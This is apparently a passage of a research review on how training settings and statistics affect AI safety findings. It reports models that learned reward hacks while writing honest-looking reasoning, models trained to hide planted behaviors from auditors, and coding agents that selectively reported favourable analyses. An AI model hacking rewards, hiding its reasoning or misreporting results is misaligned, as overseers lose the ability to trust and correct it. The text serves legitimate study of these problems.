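In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Olmo-32B learned to hack both without the penalty and with it at β = 0.02, where β sets the penalty's strength. The model trained without the penalty discussed the hack in its written reasoning, while the model trained with it often described an honest attempt to solve the problem and then submitted code that cheated. The model trained with the penalty was also less misaligned.

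The likely reason is that the penalty covers every token, including the reasoning. Each token costs roughly

β × ln(probability in trained model / probability in starting model)

If a word about cheating had a probability of 1% in the starting model and 50% in the trained one, the penalty for using it would be 0.02 × ln 50, or about 0.08. The reward outweighs that penalty if the model has to reason its way to the hack. But three simple hacks that work on every problem require no reasoning, so the model can keep the reward and avoid the penalty by writing what the starting model would have written.

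In a follow-up, UK AISI found the same effect on reasoning in three seeds of Olmo-32B. In a Qwen model, the reasoning failed to match the behavior about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch. Keeping the full penalty but also punishing mismatched reasoning made the reasoning honest, and misalignment went up. Overall, models whose reasoning admitted the hack were about three times as misaligned as those whose reasoning didn't.

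This suggests that the honesty of the reasoning affects misalignment more directly than the penalty does. The researchers think a model that reasons openly about cheating may learn a more general lesson than one that memorizes a trick. Misalignment may also be harder to detect in models with misleading reasoning. The penalty's effect on misalignment is less consistent than its effect on reasoning. In Olmo-7B with hints in the prompt, the penalty made reasoning less honest, but overall misalignment was 4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without it.

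Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether reward hacking causes misalignment because one uses a KL penalty by default and the other doesn't. The leading companies haven't disclosed whether they use one.

### Traits that are too easy to find

Researchers also use model organisms to test auditing tools, and there the danger is that the recipe makes a trait unusually easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms, including models with false beliefs about baking and models with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

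δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at token j − original activation at token j)

They then translated δ into words, or added it to the model's activations and read what the model wrote. The baking model's δ gave words such as "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with food. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many prompts.

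Overfitting is the probable cause. When every training example concerns baking, a constant push toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. Removing the push made three test models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. In one Llama model the traces disappeared, but the model also learned the false beliefs less well, so part of the improvement may be because there was less to find.

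Later benchmarks compare recipes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, using either documents about the behavior or example conversations. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, producing 56 models. The best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, helped an AI investigator identify the planted behavior in 83–87% of attempts on document-trained models. It helped much less with conversation-trained models, and hardly at all with those given the stronger training against confession. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success from 40% to 47% on the easier document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones.

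Some of these models may have shown their behavior more strongly than others. To rule this out, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and amount of data in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) until different recipes produced nearly equal rates of behavior. They used seven recipes to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion weights. Some quirks were still much easier to detect than others, and the ranking of recipes changed with the quirk and the tool. Quirks were often among the hardest to find when the team blended them into the model's original training, where the quirk examples made up less than 2.5% of the data. They were usually even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model organism's answers.

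The forum summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data didn't consistently make quirks harder to find, contrary to the earlier result. Matching the strength of the behavior may explain the difference, since mixing can weaken the behavior, but this is uncertain because the teams also used different training methods. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they tested, which suggests that the gaps between recipes aren't just noise. The researchers recommend against drawing conclusions from any single model organism.

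### When nothing happens

A reassuring result can come from training that was too weak to produce the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B by reinforcement learning on a wider range of hackable tasks, without telling them about the hacks first. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed essentially no broader misalignment. This didn't change when the prompt described cheating as evil, which made every hack an act of disobedience.

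Yudelson and Ivanov also fine-tuned both models on bad examples, which did make them misaligned. This shows that the models can become misaligned and that the tests can detect it, but not that the reinforcement learning was strong enough. They acknowledge that it may not have been. Kimi was hard to tune, and GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens near the end of its run. Two models are also too few to rule out a problem that appears in only some runs.

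There may be many more results like this. A commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions several private attempts to produce misalignment through reward hacking that failed and so went unpublished. Another comment quotes OpenAI, which found no misaligned persona in one of its models. If failures usually go unpublished, the published record makes the effect look more reliable than it is. But some of those failures may be due to poor settings. For example, some GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from documents, so they can't be used to test whether hacking causes misalignment.

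Weak model organisms can also make a safety method look effective. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that fine-tuning a model during an audit may erase the deception the audit is meant to reveal. The auditors would then see an honest model and credit their method, even though almost any fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

### Settings that remain untested

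None of these studies varied all the settings that could plausibly change its result.

| Study | Settings the researchers varied | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Model size, hidden reasoning, type of safety training | Model size under ordinary fine-tuning; the optimizer is unclear |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Model, reasoning, optimizer, learning rate for removal | One main model per recipe; SOAP with only one recipe |
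| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Source of knowledge about hacks, share of invented documents | Outsiders can't sweep the original setup |
| Golechha and colleagues | Model, KL penalty, wording of hints | No KL penalty with documents; two seeds there |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Model, mix of tasks, prompt | No KL penalty; no systematic sweep of learning rates or seeds |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Behavior, type of data, training against confession | One learning rate and LoRA rank for planting behaviors |
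| Szablewski and colleagues | Recipe, quirk, base model, data order for one quirk | Only small models; learning rate varied only to match behavior |

AuditBench includes 56 models, but all of them started with a rank-64 adapter and a learning rate of 0.00002. Rank and learning rate had large effects on subliminal learning, so they could also affect how easy a planted behavior is to find.

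## What checks would catch an artifact?

Nobody can afford to vary every setting in an experiment, so it helps to know which check catches which error and what each one costs. This is roughly the order in which a researcher would apply them:

| Check | Error it can catch | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the scope of the claim | A result from one setting presented as general | None |
| Tune each condition separately and publish the selection rule | A shared learning rate that happens to suit one method | One sweep per condition |
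| Repeat with new data samples and new training seeds | A lucky run or a lucky dataset | Multiplies the training cost |
| Verify that the seeds differ | Copies of one run counted as separate runs | Minutes |
| Run a null baseline | Structure that the analysis would find anywhere | From one pass through the model to a full retraining |
| Rescore with a continuous metric and a second metric | Jumps and rankings that come from the scoring | Little, if the outputs are on file |
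| Move the thresholds | A verdict that depends on one cutoff | Almost none |
| Match surface features such as length | An effect of length or format credited to content | New data and new runs |
| Test a second model family | A quirk of one model | A new sweep as well as new runs |

### Scope and tuning

A useful statement of scope names the models, the training method and the range of settings. For example, "Rank-32 LoRA on 6,000 bad answers misaligned this model in most seeds, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001" is much easier to test than "Bad advice misaligns language models," which is hard to test because it specifies none of these. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also stating whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternative explanations remain.

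Researchers should publish the rule they used to choose hyperparameters, because two sensible rules can give different answers. Subliminal learning, for example, looked more common when researchers picked the learning rate with the most transfer than when they picked the one with the lowest held-out loss. They should also publish the range they searched. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of the range, the sweep was too narrow.

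### What ten seeds can show

Suppose an effect appears in 3 of 10 runs. The best estimate of its true rate is 30%, but the uncertainty is large. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, this formula still gives a sensible answer when the effect appears in none of the runs.

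| Runs with the effect | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–56% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| 0 of 30 | 0–11% |
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| 30 of 100 | 22–40% |

Three runs without an effect are compatible with an effect that occurs half the time. Comparisons between two conditions are even less conclusive. If one condition shows the effect in 3 of 10 runs and another in 7 of 10, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.18. Ootani treats differences below about 30 percentage points as noise at ten seeds, but between two separate groups of ten runs, even a 40-point difference can be noise.

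New seeds should change the data as well as the training whenever the data came from a random process, such as a teacher model writing numbers. Suppose results vary between datasets with a standard deviation of σ_d, and between training runs on the same dataset with one of σ_t. With D datasets and T runs on each, the average has a variance of

σ_d²/D + σ_t²/(D × T)

If the standard deviation is 6 points between datasets and also 6 points between runs on the same dataset, ten runs on each of two datasets give a mean with a standard error of 4.4 points. Two runs on each of ten datasets reduce it to 2.3 points with the same 20 runs. Retraining many times on one dataset can therefore measure the method's effect on that dataset precisely while leaving its effect on other datasets uncertain.

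None of these checks work if the runs are identical, or if they share something that is labeled as different, as the Pythia "weight-seed" models did. Ootani found a harmless case in which networks trained with 4 and 16 processor threads had identical final weights, so treating them as two numerical environments would have counted each run twice. Comparing the runs' first few batches of data and their weights after the first update catches most such errors.

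### Comparing runs in pairs

A comparison is more sensitive if each run in one condition is paired with a run in the other that uses the same data, batch order and starting weights, because differences between seeds then largely cancel out.

The usual test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's, which ignores pairs where both runs had the same outcome. When Ootani compared one processor thread with four, 251 of the 300 pairs agreed. Of the other 49 networks, 21 grokked only with one thread and 28 only with four. If the number of threads had no overall effect, each of the 49 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would have a probability of 0.39. The result therefore shows no sign of a systematic difference. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points in favor of four threads to 2.2 in favor of one.

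By the same calculation, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreeing pairs. With five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, even if all five favor the same condition.

A result of "no difference" also needs a positive control, which is a change that should have an effect. Ootani used weight decay as the control, and the same measurement that found no overall effect of threads detected a large effect of weight decay.

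### Choosing a null baseline

A null baseline often requires no training when the method analyzes a finished model. Besides shuffled labels and randomized blocks of layers, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations or using partly trained checkpoints. These baselines test different things; randomizing one block, for example, tests whether an explanation depends on what those layers learned.

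A classifier trained on a model's activations, known as a probe, has a standard baseline of this kind. Barez and colleagues describe it as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe that gets 90% accuracy on real labels and 80% on random ones has a selectivity of only 10 points, so most of its accuracy comes from its capacity to fit labels.

A null baseline can create an artifact. The trend toward global similarity between networks largely disappeared after Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the correction itself can cause this. The chance level for the best match between layers depends on how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use, so it can change with model size. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and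 the researchers could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing them. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether networks converge globally is therefore still open, and the earlier conclusion that the trend was an artifact depended on how layers were aggregated.

### Metrics, surface features and other models

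Researchers who save raw outputs and probabilities can later rescore an experiment with a second metric. That metric should be prone to different errors from the first. For example, two judges that both reward polite wording may agree because they make the same mistake.

Moving a threshold often changes the numbers without changing the conclusion. With Ootani's stricter cutoff for grokking, the highest success rate in the weight-decay sweep fell from 90% to 70%, but success still rose and then fell as weight decay increased. The number of seeds that flipped between two kinds of processor was more sensitive to the threshold, ranging from 8 to 23 out of 100 for thresholds between 60% and 80%.

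Length is harder to control for because rewriting answers can change more than their length. One solution is to match lengths in two separate tests, shortening the long answers in one and lengthening the short answers in the other. If the effect disappears both times, length is a good explanation.

A second model family needs its own learning-rate sweep, or a model that barely trained will look resistant. Researchers should also choose the family before they see its results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that "consistent across three model families" sounds like a robustness check even if the researchers picked those three from a larger set.

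*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter check for experiments that prompt existing models. Prompts and settings that push one model toward a desired answer often fail on another. Researchers would publish their analysis plan and a rule for which future model qualifies, then run the deciding test on that model once it is released, so they can't tune their prompts to it beforehand. This adds little work, but researchers have to wait for the new model.

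### Turning stability into a number

The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues defines two measures of stability. For an interpretability method that someone has run with K seeds, where F_i is the set of features or circuits found with seed i,

seed stability = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σ Align(F_i, F_j), summed over all i ≠ j

Align is any measure of overlap between two sets, so the formula gives the average overlap between pairs of runs. If the three pairs among three dictionaries overlap by 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, the seed stability is 0.45. An average doesn't show whether some features always reappear while others never do, so the review recommends reporting which findings are stable and which depend on the seed.

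For other settings the review uses

hyperparameter sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

with lower values meaning a more robust finding. This measure has some problems. If accuracy is 90%, 92% and 94% at three settings, its sensitivity is 4/92, or 0.04. The same results written as error rates are 10%, 8% and 6%, which gives 4/8, or 0.5. The measure also tends to grow as researchers test more settings, which penalizes a thorough sweep. A plot of every result would be more informative.

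### Running every reasonable version

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the decisions in a study and the reasonable options for each, then repeat the study with every combination. A specification curve displays the results by lining up the estimates from lowest to highest above a grid that shows which options produced each one.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) counts a finding as surviving in a combination of options if the effect has the published direction and a p-value below 0.05. It then compares survival rates across the options for each decision. If a finding survives in 90% of combinations with one learning rate and 20% with another, the learning rate has a gap of 70 percentage points and is the first thing to investigate.

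In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) revisited the dispute over whether SGD beats Adam at image recognition. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and Adam's constant ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. Testing every combination of two continuous settings is impossible, so they tested 96 and fitted a statistical model to estimate the results in between. They chose each new batch of points to reduce the model's overall uncertainty. An ordinary hyperparameter search would have concentrated on the best-performing settings and revealed little about the rest.

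SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and perhaps at the very highest rates, where the estimates were less certain. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two optimizers, and ε explained almost none. The quality of a multiverse analysis depends on which options are judged reasonable. Cooper and colleagues had found that ε mattered, but one of their tests used values above a billion, far outside Bell's range.

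This check also tests only the comparison it was designed to make. Bell and colleagues compared Adam and SGD at the same learning rate each time, although the two usually work best at different rates. Their map therefore doesn't show which optimizer is better when both are well tuned, and they suggest that the choice may then matter little.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how wide a specification curve can be in language model research. It covers 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. The versions differed in model, system prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other choices. Results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting only one version.

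### Committing in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result, or at least makes the choice visible. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* provides a template for researchers to list exact model versions, full prompts and rules for handling refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during piloting, because someone who tested fifteen prompts may have registered the one that produced the expected pattern.

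*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) preregistered a training experiment to test whether small language models share children's tendency to assume that a new word refers to something they have no name for yet. The plan covered nine combinations of training settings with five paired seeds, and predicted the opposite tendency in all nine. Such a plan also needs a power calculation. With five pairs, the smallest p-value that the planned Wilcoxon test can produce is 0.031 when testing for a difference in one direction and 0.063 when testing for a difference in either direction, so a two-sided version could not have reached the planned threshold of 0.05.

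Preregistration is also useful when researchers depart from the plan. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table of its deviations. The plan was to exclude empty answers and average the scores for each scenario, but the published analysis used individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. According to the table, five of the six models would have met the criterion for harmful omissions under the original plan, and GPT-5.2 would have missed it with a p-value of 0.08. Without the registration, readers could not have known that GPT-5.2's result depended on a later decision.

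Failed predictions are also informative. Shi and colleagues preregistered tests of their theory of representations and labeled other analyses as exploratory. The main predictions held in the simple models the theory describes, but several failed in trained networks that don't meet its assumptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated interpretability, extended a pilot from 40 to 400 neurons under a plan that already contained the wording of the conclusion for each of three possible outcomes.

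*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a preregistered study still follows only one path through the possible choices. Even an honest result from a single poor learning rate is weak evidence about what happens at other learning rates. It is therefore best to preregister the whole sweep, including its range, its selection rule and the outcomes that would count against the claim.

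### An invented example with 60 runs

Suppose a team wants to test the claim that fine-tuning method A produces more misalignment than method B, and can afford 60 training runs. The numbers in this example are invented. The team decides in advance that a difference below 5 percentage points is too small to matter, and divides the runs like this:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Find a learning rate for each method | 5 rates × 2 methods × 1 seed = 10 |
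| Main comparison at the chosen rates | 10 new seeds × 2 methods = 20 |
| One lower and one higher rate | 2 rates × 5 new seeds × 2 methods = 20 |
| Harmless data at the chosen rates | 5 new seeds × 2 methods = 10 |

The team chooses each method's rate by its loss on held-out training examples, without looking at misalignment. For each new seed, the team draws a new sample of training data and gives both methods the same sample in the same order. It also saves checkpoints so that it can compare the methods at equal training loss without extra runs.

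If the paired differences in misalignment have a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin of error is 4.3 points for the main comparison, which has ten pairs (6/√10 × 2.26), and 7.4 points for each comparison with five pairs. If the difference looks similar at all three rates, pooling the 20 pairs reduces the margin to 2.8 points.

| A minus B at lower, chosen and higher rates | A minus B on harmless data | Conclusion |
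|---|---|---|
| +7, +9, +10 | 0 | Supports the claim in this range |
| 0, +2, +14 | 0 | Limits the claim to high learning rates |
| +8, +9, +9 | +9 | Limits the claim: A scores worse even without bad data |
| 0, +1, −1 | 0 | Refutes a difference of 5 points or more |
| +3, +4, +2 | 0 | Leaves the question open |

In the fourth case, the pooled interval is −2.6 to +3.1, which excludes a difference of 5 points in either direction. The main comparison alone would give an interval of −3.3 to +5.3, which includes +5. In the last case, the pooled interval is 0.4 to 6.1, so A probably causes slightly more misalignment, but the team can't tell whether the difference is large enough to matter.

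If the team had used all 60 runs on one learning rate, it would have had 30 pairs and a margin of 2.2 points, but it would have known nothing about other rates. In the second case, it would have missed the main finding. Running one pair at each of 30 rates would show the overall pattern but leave the result at any single rate very uncertain. The right division depends on which error seems more likely. For a new kind of experiment, where nobody knows the sensible range yet, it makes sense to use more of the runs to search across rates.

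Even a clear success here would cover only one model. A second family would need roughly another 60 runs.

### Where the checks run out

Researchers can't retrain a frontier model ten times, but they can repeat stages that need less compute, such as fine-tuning, or start several runs from one saved checkpoint, although neither approach tests the early part of training. For analyses of a finished model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling saved activations. They can also repeat the whole experiment in small models, but a setting that has little effect there may matter in larger ones.

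Sweeps also create more chances to select a result that arose by chance. If a team tests 20 independent settings for an effect that doesn't exist, the probability that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighboring settings usually give similar results, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem. The best of 20 equally good settings will also look about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average one. The remedy is to confirm the chosen setting with seeds that weren't used to choose it, and to publish the other 19 results.

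Deciding which settings are unreasonable is also hard. In a second study, Bell and colleagues investigated whether large batches make networks generalize worse. They discarded every network that didn't reach 99% accuracy on its training images, which removed 124 of 224 runs. Among the rest, large batches didn't worsen generalization on two of the three image collections as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. This rule is fair because it doesn't depend on the outcome under study, but it wasn't sufficient. On the third collection, 22 networks passed even though none got more than 1% of new images right. The formal evidence that batch size and learning rate interact was also weak, favoring an interaction by less than two to one.

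### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents that write code and run experiments make large sweeps much easier to run, but they also make selective reporting easier. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that these systems can quickly try many candidates and keep the most favorable.

The clearest evidence comes from data analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A single analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request for a compelling finding surely contributed, but people make similar requests in practice.

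The agents also behaved inconsistently. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On another dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search and still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because the data had already influenced which tests they counted.

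Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-values. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and calculate

λ = P(agent picks this analysis when it looks favorable) / P(agent picks this analysis)

By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the original. If λ is 2, a reported 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction reduced false findings to about 5%. The method requires many reruns, and it corrects only for the agent's choices, not for those of a person who keeps rewriting the prompt. For training experiments, it would probably have to resample finished runs, since retraining every time would take too much compute.

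*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) applied a null baseline to the agent itself. OpenAI's Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled to destroy any relationships. The paper also tested small changes that shouldn't matter, such as renaming columns or stating an expected answer in the prompt. A single run could produce a "yes" for all 11 datasets, but for six of them the repeated runs didn't support that answer, either because the average answer was "no" or because the answers were too similar to those for shuffled data.

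Codex sometimes found a strong relationship even in the shuffled data, in some cases because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. When asked how stable its conclusion was, an agent gave estimates that correlated only weakly with the actual stability (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). Human analysts aren't necessarily more consistent, since 29 human reports on a question about red cards in soccer varied more than the agent's.

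There is less evidence about agents that do machine learning research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, says that single seeds, missing variance estimates and missing null baselines are widespread in their studies. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two case studies in which agents reported results selectively rather than inventing them. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model calls from two projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results, which some collaborators thought they had settled on too early.

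An agent's work is easier to audit than a person's because software can record every run automatically. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* required the systems it tested to log every trial, so a reader can compare what an agent ran with what it reported. Agents can also do the auditing. In the procedure from *When AI Analysts Disagree*, they rerun a published study under many alternative choices, then look up what its authors wrote about the choices that matter most. If the authors say a robustness check made no difference, an agent repeats the check and reports the numbers.
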